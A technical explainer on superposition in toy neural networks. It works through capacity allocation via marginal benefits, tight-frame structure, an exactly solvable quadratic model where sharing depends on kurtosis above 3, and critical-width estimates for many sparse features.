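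Setting $a(2-C)=\lambda$ gives $C=2-\lambda/a$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. At $\lambda=3$ the first feature gets a full dimension, because its marginal benefit is still 6 at capacity 1. The two middle features get $2-3/2=1/2$ each. The last feature gets nothing, because its marginal benefit is only 1 even at capacity 0. The shares add up to 2, so $\lambda=3$ is the right threshold.

A feature with capacity $C$ lowers the loss by $a(2C-C^2/2)$ in total. Sharing the second dimension between the two middle features lowers the loss by $1.75+1.75=3.5$, while giving all of it to one of them lowers the loss by only 3.

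Diminishing returns don't guarantee sharing, though. With one dimension, the most important feature gets all of it, because its last increment of capacity is worth 6 and the first increment for either middle feature is worth 4. With three dimensions, the three most important features get one each. Sharing happens only at $m=2$, where the two middle features are equally important and split the remaining dimension.

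They don't have to be exactly equal. Change the importance of one middle feature from 2 to $x$ and solve again. For $x$ between 1 and 4 its share is

$$C=\frac{2x-2}{x+2}$$

The share rises smoothly from 0 at $x=1$, through 1/2 at $x=2$, to 1 at $x=4$. With these curves, the two features share the dimension when neither is more than twice as important as the other. As with three features in two dimensions, a feature's share also depends on the importance of the others. A feature of importance 3 gets 0.8 of a dimension here, but it would get a whole one if the other feature had an importance of 1.

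### What changes when returns rise

If the marginal benefit is instead $a(1+C)$, each increment of capacity is worth more than the last. A full dimension is still worth $1.5a$, and only the order in which the benefit arrives has changed.

| Importance | Share, diminishing returns | Marginal benefit there | Share, rising returns | Marginal benefit there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
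| 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under rising returns, one of the two middle features gets the whole second dimension, and it doesn't matter which. This allocation lowers the loss by 3, whereas an equal split would lower it by only 2.5.

The equal split still satisfies the three conditions, since both features have a marginal benefit of 3 at capacity 1/2. The conditions are necessary for an optimum, but they are sufficient only when returns don't rise. To see what goes wrong, move $\varepsilon$ of capacity between two features whose marginal benefits are equal. The first-order change in the loss is zero, and the second-order change is

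$$-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,(b_i'+b_j')$$

where $b'$ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve. If both curves rise, the loss falls whichever way the capacity moves. At an optimum, no two features can then both have partial shares. A single feature can't have one either, because the others have 0 or 1 and the total is a whole number. So every feature gets a full dimension or nothing. In between lies the case of constant returns, where two equally important features can split a dimension in any proportion without changing the loss.

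Rising returns also create poor solutions that small steps can't improve. Suppose a feature of importance 2 has a full dimension and a feature of importance 3 has none. The marginal benefit of capacity is 4 for the first feature and 3 for the second, so moving a little capacity from the first to the second raises the loss. Moving the whole dimension would lower the loss by 1.5.

### Where diminishing returns come from

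The rule doesn't determine which way the curves slope, but the share of variance that Shi and colleagues calculated for an antipodal pair of on/off features, $1-p/(1-p)$, gives a rough idea. At $p=0.1$, the first half-dimension recovers 89% of a feature's variance and the second adds the remaining 11%, so returns diminish steeply. At $p=0.4$, the first half recovers 33% and the second adds 67%, so returns rise. The two halves are worth the same at $p=1/3$, which matches the earlier boundary between sharing and dropping because this is the same comparison written in terms of capacity. This checks the curve at only three points, but it suggests that returns diminish when features are sparse and rise when they are dense.

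Sachan, a co-author of Scherlis and colleagues' paper at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, hypothesized that sparsity and diminishing returns are probably fundamentally linked in networks in general. Sparser features led to more sharing in every model the team looked at, and on the team's account sharing requires diminishing returns. The link is a theorem in the quadratic model of the next section.

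Marginal benefit may also rise at first and fall later. Suppose three dimensions are shared among eight identical features, and the marginal benefit of each feature is $6C(1-C)$ at capacity $C$. The total benefit of capacity $C$ is then $3C^2-2C^3$, and the benefit per unit of capacity is highest at $C=3/4$. The best allocation gives 3/4 of a dimension to each of four features and none to the other four.

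Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU toy model on 10,000 equally important and equally sparse features, with 50 active on average. At small widths, the features split into a group with sizable embedding vectors and a group with almost none, and the first group always had more features than the model had dimensions. If marginal benefit fell everywhere, all the features would get the same small share of capacity, and if it rose everywhere, $m$ features would get a dimension each. A marginal benefit curve that rises and then falls would produce the split, but a single fixed curve can't fully explain these results, because it would keep the number of represented features per dimension constant until every feature had a share. In these runs, that number changes with the width. The benefit of giving capacity to one feature seems to depend on how many others the model represents.

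### Two assumptions about the budget

The argument assumes that extra capacity never hurts. Otherwise the best allocation might leave some of the available capacity unused, as two unit vectors at 45° do, and features would not compete for dimensions.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,200 trained ReLU toy models with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. In nearly all of them, the capacities added up to approximately $m$, with a little slack at high sparsity, as expected if more capacity always helps, at least for equally important features.

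The other assumption is that some weight matrix can realize every allocation. The rule treats capacities as numbers that one can set freely, but a network can only set weights, and it isn't obvious that vectors with capacities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 even exist in a plane. They do. When there is one more feature than there are dimensions, let $v$ be the vector with entries $v_i=\sqrt{1-C_i}$. Its squared length is $n-m=1$, and the matrix

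$$W^\top W=I-vv^\top$$

has rank $m$ and gives exactly the capacities we want. For the first feature, the squared length is 0.9 and the dot products with the other two vectors are $-0.2$ and $-0.22$, so its capacity is $0.81/(0.81+0.04+0.05)=0.9$.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix exists for any number of features, as long as the capacities are each between 0 and 1 and add up to $m$. The main step in their proof rotates two columns of a matrix into each other, which moves capacity from one feature to the other without changing the total.

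### Matrices that use the whole budget

So every full allocation of capacity is possible. But the vectors may still have the wrong lengths for minimizing the loss, because a matrix that uses the full capacity has a fairly rigid structure.

Ivanov and colleagues derive this structure with a short argument. Let $F=WW^\top=\sum_j w_jw_j^\top$, and suppose $W$ has rank $m$, so that $F$ has an inverse. The denominator in the capacity of feature $i$ is $w_i^\top F w_i$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

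$$|w_i|^4\le (w_i^\top F w_i)(w_i^\top F^{-1}w_i),\qquad\text{so}\qquad C_i\le w_i^\top F^{-1}w_i$$

The terms on the right add up to the trace of $F^{-1}F$, which is $m$. This proves the budget limit again. It also shows that a matrix reaches the limit only when every inequality is an equality, which requires every embedding vector $w_i$ to be an eigenvector of $F$, with $Fw_i=\mu_i w_i$ for some number $\mu_i$.

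Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are at right angles. The features therefore fall into groups, or *blocks*, each in its own subspace, and features in different blocks don't interfere. Within a block the vectors cover all directions evenly, meaning that their squared projections onto any unit direction in the subspace add up to the same number $\mu$. Mathematicians call such a set of vectors a *tight frame*. Capacities and lengths in a block then obey

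$$C_i=\frac{|w_i|^2}{\mu},\qquad \sum_{i\in\text{block}}C_i=d$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the block's subspace. A dedicated feature is a block by itself, with $d=1$. An antipodal pair is a block of two features with $d=1$, and a regular pentagon is a block of five with $d=2$. (Different blocks can have the same $\mu$, as two antipodal pairs of unit vectors do.) Scherlis and colleagues independently prove that all matrices that use the whole budget have this form.

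Ivanov and colleagues also tested the predicted relation between capacity and squared length on the roughly 3.3 million features in their trained models. The relation held best at lower sparsity. In very sparse models, some features spread over several of the subspaces.

The second assumption can fail because of the relation between capacity and length. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, a feature that is active alone comes out as $|w_i|^2x_i$ if we ignore the bias, so a length near 1 is best. Suppose the benefit curves imply shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in a single dimension. An antipodal pair with these capacities exists, but the model would scale one feature by four times as much as the other. Rescaling the pair by a common factor can't bring both lengths near 1.

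If all the vectors in a block have length 1, they must have equal capacities, so $k$ features in $d$ dimensions get $d/k$ each. Small blocks therefore allow only a few fractions. If the marginal-benefit curves imply a share of 0.55, a pair can provide only 1/2 and a triangle only 2/3. Each block's total capacity is a whole number, so unless blocks merge, capacity can move between them only in whole dimensions. Marginal benefits may then differ between blocks, in which case no single $\lambda$ applies to all of them.

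Scherlis and colleagues describe a trade-off between large and small blocks. A network with one large block can divide capacity freely, but the capacities then fix the feature vectors' lengths up to a common scale. A network with many small blocks can scale each block separately, but it can divide capacity less freely. One large block has no disadvantage in their quadratic model, because the best squared lengths there are proportional to capacity anyway. The ReLU model tends to form small blocks, and its features often have a capacity close to 1/2 over a wide range of importances, so the marginal-benefit rule predicts its capacities less exactly.

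Small blocks also make a network easier to interpret, because one can choose axes that each respond to only a few features. In a large block, any choice of axes mixes many features together.

### Could training produce rising returns?

If diminishing returns cause sharing, changing the returns might eliminate it. A reader responding to the authors' summary of their paper on the forum LessWrong suggested training a network as usual, then fine-tuning it with a loss under which the features it has learned no longer have diminishing returns.

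Sachan agreed that rising returns would lead to neurons that each respond to one feature, but couldn't say how to write such a loss. A penalty on diminishing returns has to measure capacity, and the authors had no general way to define capacity across architectures and loss functions. Their formula also needs a list of the features, which is missing for networks trained on real data. The authors thought that with such a list, one could also calculate the marginal benefits layer by layer in larger networks.

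The reader then proposed working around the missing list by searching for the single direction with the most problematic returns, flattening its curve, training some more and repeating. The authors thought this was worth trying but expected mixtures of features to cause difficulty. Marginal benefit isn't a linear function of the embedding vector, so a mixture of several features can have a higher marginal benefit than any real feature. The search might keep finding such mixtures and treating them as features.

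Even a successful method would have a drawback. In the four-feature example, rising returns removed the third feature instead of making room for it, which left the network with less information. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, similarly notes that reducing superposition by making features less sparse leaves the model with only its most important features. The review also describes experiments with toy models that added neurons instead, which reduced the mixing but required more computation. It considers it unsettled whether designers should encourage neurons with a single meaning at all.

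Adding neurons increases the total capacity without changing the features' marginal-benefit curves. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) tests a way to do this with a fixed number of nonzero weights, by splitting each neuron into several with fewer connections. The tasks are Boolean, with features that are known logical clauses, so the capacity formula applies directly. Shi and colleagues report that the method reduced the mixing of features and improved accuracy, especially where many features had to share neurons.

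Capacity has no general definition, partly because the literature uses the word for several quantities. Shi and colleagues count seven, including the number of distinguishable messages a layer can hold and the width a linear readout needs. None of these can directly replace $C_i$ in the allocation problem, but the three conditions don't depend on the formula for $C_i$. They require only a quantity that features compete for, a limit on its total, and a loss that depends on how the network divides it.

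Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, supply such a quantity for neurons. Their isolation score $s_i$ compares the signal from feature $i$ with the interference from other features, in the neuron that matches feature $i$ best. They assume that a network with $m$ neurons maximizes

$$\sum_i I_i\log(1+s_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i s_i\le \kappa m$$

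where $\kappa$ is a constant. The marginal benefit is $I_i/(1+s_i)$, which always diminishes. Setting it equal to $\lambda$ gives $s_i=I_i/\lambda-1$ for features with importance above $\lambda$, and zero for the rest. Unlike $C_i$, the score has no maximum, so the most important features keep getting cleaner as the network grows.

If the importance of the $r$-th most important feature is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$, the number of features above any fixed level of isolation grows as $m^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=2$, for example, a hundred times as many neurons gives only ten times as many cleanly isolated features. Dravid and colleagues used neurons that respond alike in independently trained models as a proxy for such features. In language models with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the count of these neurons grew with exponents between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. The rule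 would give these exponents if $\beta$ were between about 1.4 and 2, but this is only weak support for the rule because the calculation assumes the power law for importance and does not measure $\beta$.

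## Theory: a quadratic model that can be solved exactly

The allocation rule requires each feature's marginal-benefit curve, which has no simple formula in the ReLU model. Scherlis and colleagues therefore built a second toy model that squares its hidden values instead of passing them through a ReLU. In this model, one can calculate the curves exactly and use them to find the best capacity for every feature.

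### The model

The network has to compute a single number from the features:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^n v_i x_i^2$$

Here the importance of feature $i$ is its coefficient $v_i$, which is positive. The network forms $m$ linear combinations of the features, squares each one, and adds up the squares and a constant:

$$\hat y=\sum_{a=1}^m (Wx)_a^2+c=|h|^2+c$$

The loss is the squared error $(\hat y-y)^2$. When $m=n$, the network can compute $y$ perfectly by giving each feature its own dimension and an embedding vector of squared length $v_i$, but it can't do this when $m<n$.

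The network squares each hidden coordinate separately, but its output depends only on the length of $h$, which rotations don't change. So here too, a feature can have a dedicated dimension without having a dedicated neuron.

Take two features with $v_1=v_2=1$ and one dimension, and let $W=[1,1]$. The output is

$$(x_1+x_2)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2+2x_1x_2$$

The output is exactly right if at most one feature is active. If the features are 2 and 1, the target is 5 but the output is 9. If they are 2 and −1, the target is still 5 but the output is 1. Using $[1,-1]$ instead swaps the two errors. Unlike in the ReLU model, positive and negative overlaps are equally bad.

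### The expected loss

Suppose the features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment $k=E[x_i^4]$. Because the variance is 1, $k$ is also the *kurtosis*, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance. Sparse features have large kurtosis because they are usually near zero and occasionally far from it.

Let $\Delta=W^\top W-\mathrm{diag}(v)$, so that the error is $\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}x_ix_j+c$. The best constant $c$ cancels the mean of the sum, which leaves its variance. Each $x_i^2$ has variance $k-1$. Each product $x_ix_j$ of two different features has variance 1 and appears twice in the sum. None of these terms are correlated with one another, so

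$$L=(k-1)\sum_i\big(|w_i|^2-v_i\big)^2+2\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum covers correlations that exist in the data. The covariance of the target with $x_i^2$ is $(k-1)v_i$, and the covariance of the network's output with $x_i^2$ is $(k-1)|w_i|^2$. The two match when the embedding vector $w_i$ has squared length $v_i$.

The second sum comes from correlations that are present in the network's output but not in the target. The target is uncorrelated with the product $x_ix_j$, but the output's covariance with that product is $2\,w_i\cdot w_j$. Scherlis and colleagues call these correlations "hallucinated". In the example above, the output is higher when the two features have the same sign, although the target doesn't depend on their signs.

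Dividing the whole loss by $k-1$ doesn't change the best weights and shows that hallucinated correlations matter less as kurtosis rises. When kurtosis is high, a network with too few dimensions may therefore do better by reproducing more of the true correlations and accepting some hallucinated ones.

The formula requires features to be independent, not just uncorrelated. Suppose two features take positive and negative values equally often but are never active together. They are uncorrelated, but their product $x_1x_2$ is always zero, so $W=[1,1]$ computes the target perfectly and the two features can share a dimension without error.

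### From the loss to the capacities

Write $\ell_i=|w_i|^2$ for the squared length of an embedding vector. By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature $i$ with all the other features add up to $\ell_i^2/C_i-\ell_i^2$. Substituting this into the loss gives

$$L=\sum_i\Big[(k-1)(\ell_i-v_i)^2+2\ell_i^2\Big(\frac1{C_i}-1\Big)\Big]$$

Each bracket contains only one feature's length and capacity. The feature's overlaps with particular other features matter only through $C_i$. The previous section's simplifying assumption, that a feature's marginal benefit depends only on its own capacity, is exactly true in this model.

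For a given capacity, setting the derivative with respect to $\ell_i$ to zero gives the best squared length:

$$\ell_i=\frac{(k-1)\,v_iC_i}{2+(k-3)\,C_i}$$

When the feature has a full dimension, this is $v_i$. When it has less capacity, the vector should be shorter, which makes the model underestimate the feature's contribution but also reduces interference.

Differentiating the bracket with respect to $C_i$ then gives the marginal benefit. (The best length changes with capacity too, but at the best length a small change has no first-order effect on the loss.)

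$$b_i=\frac{2\ell_i^2}{C_i^2}=2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{2+(k-3)\,C_i}\right)^2$$

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by $k-3$, so marginal benefit falls as capacity grows when $k$ is above 3, rises when $k$ is below 3, and stays constant when $k=3$. At a kurtosis of 18, for example, it falls from $144.5v_i^2$ at zero capacity to $2v_i^2$ at a full dimension.

So for $k<3$, no feature shares at the optimum, and the $m$ features with the largest $v_i$ get a dimension each.

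For $k>3$, features with partial shares must have equal marginal benefits, which here means equal values of $\ell_i/C_i$. Call this common value $\mu$. It plays the same role as the $\mu$ of a tight frame, in which $C_i=|w_i|^2/\mu$. A weight matrix with the required lengths and capacities therefore exists, and all the sharing features can sit in a single block. Solving for the capacity gives

$$C_i=\frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\mu-2}{k-3}$$

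As before, results above 1 count as 1, results below 0 count as 0, and the capacities must add up to $m$, which determines $\mu$. In terms of importance:

- a feature gets its own dimension if $v_i\ge\mu$;
- it shares if $2\mu/(k-1)<v_i<\mu$;
- the network drops it if $v_i\le 2\mu/(k-1)$.

Two features can therefore both have partial shares only if their importances differ by less than a factor of $(k-1)/2$, which is 8.5 at a kurtosis of 18.

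When marginal benefit falls for every feature, an allocation that satisfies the conditions of the previous section is optimal. A matrix exists that achieves this allocation, so no other weights have a lower expected loss. This solution doesn't rely on a list of candidates, unlike the comparisons of two and three features in the ReLU model.

### Why the dividing line is at 3

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. To see why this matters, rewrite the loss as

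$$L=2\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}^2+(k-3)\sum_i\Delta_{ii}^2$$

The first sum is the squared distance between the matrices $W^\top W$ and $\mathrm{diag}(v)$. The second puts extra weight on the diagonal entries, which contain the true correlations. At $k=3$ this extra weight vanishes, and the problem, as in the linear toy model, is to find the matrix of rank at most $m$ closest to a diagonal matrix. The solution is again to keep its $m$ largest entries.

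The extra weight is zero for normal inputs because independent normal variables with equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation. A rotation can turn $x_1x_2$ into a difference of two squares, so an error in a product can't matter less than an equivalent error in the squares. Sparse features don't have this symmetry because most inputs lie along or near the feature axes.

Two equally important features in one dimension show the threshold directly. With $v_1=v_2=1$, dropping one feature has a loss of $k-1$. Storing both with squared length $\ell$ has a loss of

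$$2(k-1)(1-\ell)^2+4\ell^2$$

At $\ell=1$ the loss from sharing is 4, so sharing beats dropping only if $k$ is above 5. The best squared length is $(k-1)/(k+1)$, which lowers the loss to $4(k-1)/(k+1)$. This is less than $k-1$, the loss from dropping, exactly when $k$ is above 3. For kurtosis between 3 and 5, sharing beats dropping only because the network can shorten the vectors.

Training might not find the best weights described above, but there is good evidence that it does at $k=3$. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) analyze a network of this type with normal inputs and small random initial weights. The target is a sum of squares along many perpendicular directions, whose importances fall off as a power law. In the high-dimensional limit, gradient descent with very small steps learns the directions one after another, starting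 with the most important. The time to learn each direction is inversely proportional to its importance, and learning stops once the network has used approximately its whole width. The remaining loss comes from the less important directions that didn't fit, so training reaches the all-or-nothing allocation.

When all the importances are equal, the optimum is no longer unique. At $k=3$, the network can project the features onto any $m$-dimensional subspace with the same loss, so every allocation that uses the whole budget is optimal. Ben Arous and colleagues find the same symmetry in a network that is too narrow for its target. In that case, their measure of how well the network has learned a given direction may never reach 1, and they replace it with one that compares whole subspaces.

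Less is known about training at other values of $k$. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2019), in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function*, allow any centred, independent and identically distributed inputs with a finite fourth moment, but their guarantee is for wide networks. If there are at least as many neurons as inputs and the target uses every input direction, any full-rank weights where the gradient of the expected loss vanishes are a global minimum. A network with $m<n$ can't have full rank in this sense. For such networks, Gamarnik and colleagues prove only that the loss stays above a positive bound that depends partly on the second and fourth moments of the inputs. Their result doesn't rule out a narrow network getting stuck in a poor arrangement.

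### How sparse the features must be

To turn kurtosis into sparsity, suppose a feature is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a value $z$ with mean zero. Its kurtosis is then the kurtosis of $z$ divided by $p$. A uniform distribution centred on zero has a kurtosis of 1.8, so the feature has

$$k=\frac{1.8}{p}$$

This equals 3 at $p=0.6$. If features are active on more than 60% of inputs, the best allocation is all-or-nothing. If they are active less often, features of similar importance may share dimensions.

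Other distributions give other dividing lines:

| Feature | Kurtosis | Sharing can be optimal when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active values $+a$ or $-a$, equally likely | $1/p$ | $p<0.33$ |
| Active values uniform between $-a$ and $a$ | $1.8/p$ | $p<0.6$ |
| Active values normal | $3/p$ | $p<1$ |
| 1 with probability $p$, else 0, then centred and rescaled | $1/(p(1-p))-3$ | $p<0.21$ or $p>0.79$ |

The first two thresholds are close to those for an antipodal pair of equally important features in the ReLU model, which were 1/3 for on/off features and 0.57 for uniform ones. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two calculations have little in common and the ReLU features were never negative.

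In the last row, a feature that is on 90% of the time has the same kurtosis as one that is on 10% of the time, because after centring, its rare absences are the outliers. A feature also doesn't have to be sparse to have high kurtosis. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, has a kurtosis of 6 even if the feature is active on every input. Kurtosis is the quantity that matters in this model, and sparsity is one way to raise it. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against treating sparsity as a universal criterion for sharing. They write that applying the threshold to another model requires first specifying which moment matters, how the features are centred and what the loss is.

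### Six features in three dimensions

Now take $n=6$ features and $m=3$ dimensions, with uniform values and $p=0.1$, so that $k=18$. Five features have importance 1 and the other has importance $V$. As long as all six share, the capacities add up to 3 when

$$\mu=\frac{(k-1)(n-1+V)}{(k-3)m+2n}=\frac{17\,(5+V)}{57}$$

The capacity of the first feature is then

$$C_1=\frac1{15}\left(\frac{57V}{5+V}-2\right)$$

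| Importance $V$ | Capacity of the first feature | Capacity of each other feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 or less | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 2.13 or more | 1 | 0.40 |

At $V=1$, giving each of the six features half a dimension results in a total loss of 10.7. Giving three features a full dimension each and dropping the other three would result in a loss of 51.

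The capacity rises steadily between the two ends, without jumping or clustering at simple fractions such as 1/2, because all the features that share dimensions are in one large block.

Setting $C_1$ to 0 and to 1 gives the two boundaries for any $k$. The network drops the first feature when

$$V\le\frac{2(n-1)}{(k-3)m+2(n-1)}$$

and gives it a dedicated dimension when

$$V\ge\frac{(k-1)(n-1)}{(k-3)(m-1)+2(n-1)}$$

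| Firing probability $p$ | Kurtosis | Dropped up to $V$ = | Own dimension from $V$ = |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.46 |

On a phase diagram, the sharing region is a wedge that starts at $p=0.6$, $V=1$ and widens as the features become sparser. For $p$ above 0.6, the features never share, and the first feature's capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as $V$ passes 1. Scherlis and colleagues compare the tip of the wedge to a critical point in physics, where a line of abrupt changes ends and changes become gradual, though they are unsure how far the analogy goes.

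As $p$ shrinks, the lower boundary of the wedge goes to zero, so even a very unimportant feature eventually gets some capacity. But the upper boundary levels off at $(n-1)/(m-1)$, which is 2.5 here, so a feature more than 2.5 times as important as each of the other five keeps its own dimension however sparse the features are.

The limit comes from how the network handles extremely sparse features. When $k$ is very large, almost all the weight is on the true correlations, so every sharing feature gets nearly its ideal squared length $v_i$. The network then minimizes the remaining interference by spreading the total squared length evenly over the dimensions. It can't do this if one feature has more than a dimension's equal share of squared length, so that feature gets its own dimension. This requires the feature to have at least $1/m$ of the total importance, and at $V=2.5$ it has 2.5 out of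 7.5, or a third. With only one dimension, a feature would need all the importance to reach this limit, so any two features with nonzero importance end up sharing if they are sparse enough, as they did in the ReLU model.

### The two roles of sparsity

The quadratic model assumes that every feature has variance 1, so a feature that is active less often must take larger values when active. With uniform values, the range is $\pm5.5$ at $p=0.1$ and $\pm17.3$ at $p=0.01$. Dropping a feature of importance 1 causes a loss of $k-1$, which rises from 17 to 179 as $p$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The loss from interference between two features with given embedding vectors doesn't change, because the larger values exactly offset the rarer overlaps. Sparsity therefore affects the solution only by increasing the benefit of representing a feature relative to the loss from interference.

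In the ReLU model the range of values stays fixed, so sparsity also reduces how much a feature contributes to the loss. Dropping a feature of importance 1 gives a loss of $p/3-p^2/4$, so representing a feature that is ten times rarer can reduce the loss by about a tenth as much.

If all features have the same $p$, the second effect doesn't change the best allocation in the quadratic model, because switching from a fixed variance to a fixed range only multiplies the whole loss by a constant. The effect matters when some features are rarer than others.

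The solution extends to that case. If feature $i$ has its own kurtosis $k_i$, the loss still splits into one bracket per feature, with $k_i$ in place of $k$, and the formulas for the capacities hold as long as every $k_i$ is above 3. To use a fixed range, one rescales each feature to variance 1 and multiplies its importance by its original variance. (The capacities below refer to the rescaled features.)

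Take six features with equal coefficients in three dimensions again, and let five of them be active on 10% of inputs and the sixth on only 1%:

| Scale of the rare feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each other feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same variance as the others | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Same range as the others | 0.05 | 0.59 |

With equal variances, the rare feature gets slightly more capacity than the others, because its interference matters less. With equal ranges, its variance is a tenth of theirs, and it gets only a twentieth of a dimension. But its bracket in the loss is still 83% smaller than if the network had dropped it, because a feature with such high kurtosis gets most of its benefit from the first small amount of capacity.

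More generally, suppose active values are uniform between −1 and 1. The variance is then $p_i/3$, and a feature gets its own dimension if

$$\frac{v_ip_i}{3}\ge\mu$$

while the network drops it if

$$v_i\Big(0.6-\frac{p_i}{3}\Big)\le2\mu$$

For a given $\mu$, a feature that is ten times rarer needs a coefficient ten times as large to get a dedicated dimension. The threshold for being represented at all hardly depends on $p_i$ once the feature is rare, because the two effects of sparsity nearly cancel, as they did for the very rare new feature in the ReLU model.

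## Theory: thousands of sparse features at once

The ReLU model is hard to solve exactly beyond two or three features, but it becomes easier with thousands. Each feature then overlaps slightly with so many others that only the total interference matters, and a few averages describe that total well. The mean number of features active on an input is $E=np$.

As in the small cases, if features are rare, independent and equally important, it is never optimal to give $m$ of them a dimension each and drop the rest, because adding an antipodal partner removes more error than it adds through interference. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, active values are uniform between 0 and 2, so the partner removes $4p/3-p^2$ of error and interference adds $4p^2/3$. At $p=0.005$, the added error is only 0.5% of the error removed.

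The argument rules out one layout but doesn't show which is best. Even if every dimension held an antipodal pair, a layer with 100 dimensions would store only 200 of 10,000 features. To store more, the model has to let each feature overlap with many others.

### Interference as noise

Suppose all $n$ embedding vectors have length 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature $i$ is

$$x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j$$

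If the sum has many small terms, it is approximately normally distributed. The bias can cancel its mean, so the damage depends on its variance, which is proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps. By the definition of capacity, this sum of squared overlaps is $1/C_i-1$. Capacities average at most $m/n$, so the sums of squared overlaps average at least $n/m-1$, and the average reaches this minimum only if every feature has capacity $m/n$.

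Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, prove the same limit for a model that writes features with one matrix and reads them with another. For active values between 0 and 1, the average variance of the noise is at least

$$\Big(\frac p3-\frac{p^2}4\Big)\Big(\frac nm-1\Big)$$

When $p$ and $m/n$ are both small, this is about $E/(3m)$. The noise therefore depends on the number of active features per dimension and hardly at all on the total number of features.

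Cowsik and colleagues trained such models with up to 8,192 identical features, over a range of sparsities and widths. As $n$ grew, the features differed less and less in the factor by which the model multiplied them, in their biases and in the noise they received. With 512 features at $p=0.045$, for example, the factor was $1.29\pm0.01$ and the biases were $-0.18\pm0.01$.

They also built a set of weights by hand from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s with perpendicular columns. They kept $m$ of its columns and, after scaling, used row $i$ as the embedding vector of feature $i$. The resulting overlaps form an intricate pattern unlike anything in a trained model, but once they had tuned one shared strength and one shared bias, the loss was essentially the same as a trained model's. Which features overlap with which seems to make no difference here, as long as each receives the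 same small amount of noise, whereas the exact arrangement mattered with five features in a plane.

### When the layer is too narrow for every feature

Equal shares minimize the noise if the model stores all $n$ features, but storing all of them may not be worthwhile. In the runs of Guo and colleagues with 10,000 identical features and $E=50$, the features in narrow layers split into a represented group and a dropped one, and the biases fell into the same two groups. Training produced the split, since every embedding vector had started at length 1 in a random direction. In wide layers there was only one group, with nearly equal embedding lengths and biases. Guo and colleagues call the two regimes partial and full representation. The two groups merge at the *critical width*.

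The estimate assumes that the model represents $r$ features with equal lengths and biases, drops the other $n-r$, and receives normally distributed noise with the smallest possible variance.

Dropping a feature costs about $4p/3$. The cost of representing one comes mostly from the bias. Inactive features outnumber active ones by about $1/p$ to 1, so the bias has to stop nearly all the noise on them from getting through the ReLU. In the limit of very rare features, it has to sit about $\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$ standard deviations below zero, which is 3.3 at $p=0.005$. This negative bias also lowers the output when the feature is active. Longer vectors compensate on average but not for every value, and the remaining error is about

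$$\frac23\,p^2\,\frac rm\,\ln\frac1p$$

per represented feature. The total loss is then

$$r\cdot\frac23\,p^2\,\frac rm\,\ln\frac1p+(n-r)\,\frac{4p}3$$

The first term grows with $r^2$, because each additional feature brings its own error and also adds noise to all the others. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives

$$r=\frac{m}{p\ln(1/p)}$$

until $r$ reaches $n$. That happens at the critical width

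$$m^*=np\ln\frac1p=E\ln\frac nE$$

Comparing only the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from representing it would give half this width, because that comparison ignores the noise the feature adds to other features.

| $p$ | $E$ when $n$ = 10,000 | Critical width | Capacity of each feature there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 10 | 69 | 0.007 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 265 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 461 | 0.046 |

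The formula implies that the model uses capacity most efficiently when each represented feature gets $p\ln(1/p)$ of a dimension. If there isn't enough capacity to give every feature that much, the model does better to drop some features than to give all of them less. The same kind of allocation appeared in the earlier example, where four of eight identical features got 3/4 of a dimension each. Here the efficient share is so small that the model can represent dozens of features per dimension.

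In the formula, this share does not depend on the width, so the number of represented features per dimension should be constant below the critical width. In the trained models, it rose with width and peaked near the transition. Guo and colleagues explain that the prediction requires $\ln(n/E)$ to be much larger than 1, which no experiment can achieve. When they minimized the approximate loss numerically instead of using the formula, the predicted number of represented features agreed well with the trained models.

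### How well the experiments fit

At $E=50$, the trained models reached full representation by a width of 350, compared with 265 from the formula. Guo and colleagues also varied $E$ and the width together. When they divided each width by $E\ln(n/E)$, the transitions lined up, so the formula describes how the critical width scales even if the exact value it gives is off.

The loss behaves differently on the two sides of the transition. Well below the critical width, nearly all of it comes from dropped features. It is then about $4E/(3n)$ per feature, so doubling $E$ doubles it, and extra width helps only slowly. Well above the critical width the loss is about

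$$\frac{2E^2}{3mn}\ln\frac nE$$

Doubling the width now halves the loss, and doubling $E$ nearly quadruples it. For $n=10{,}000$ and $E=50$, the two formulas give a loss of 0.0067 well below the transition and 0.0009 at $m=1{,}000$.

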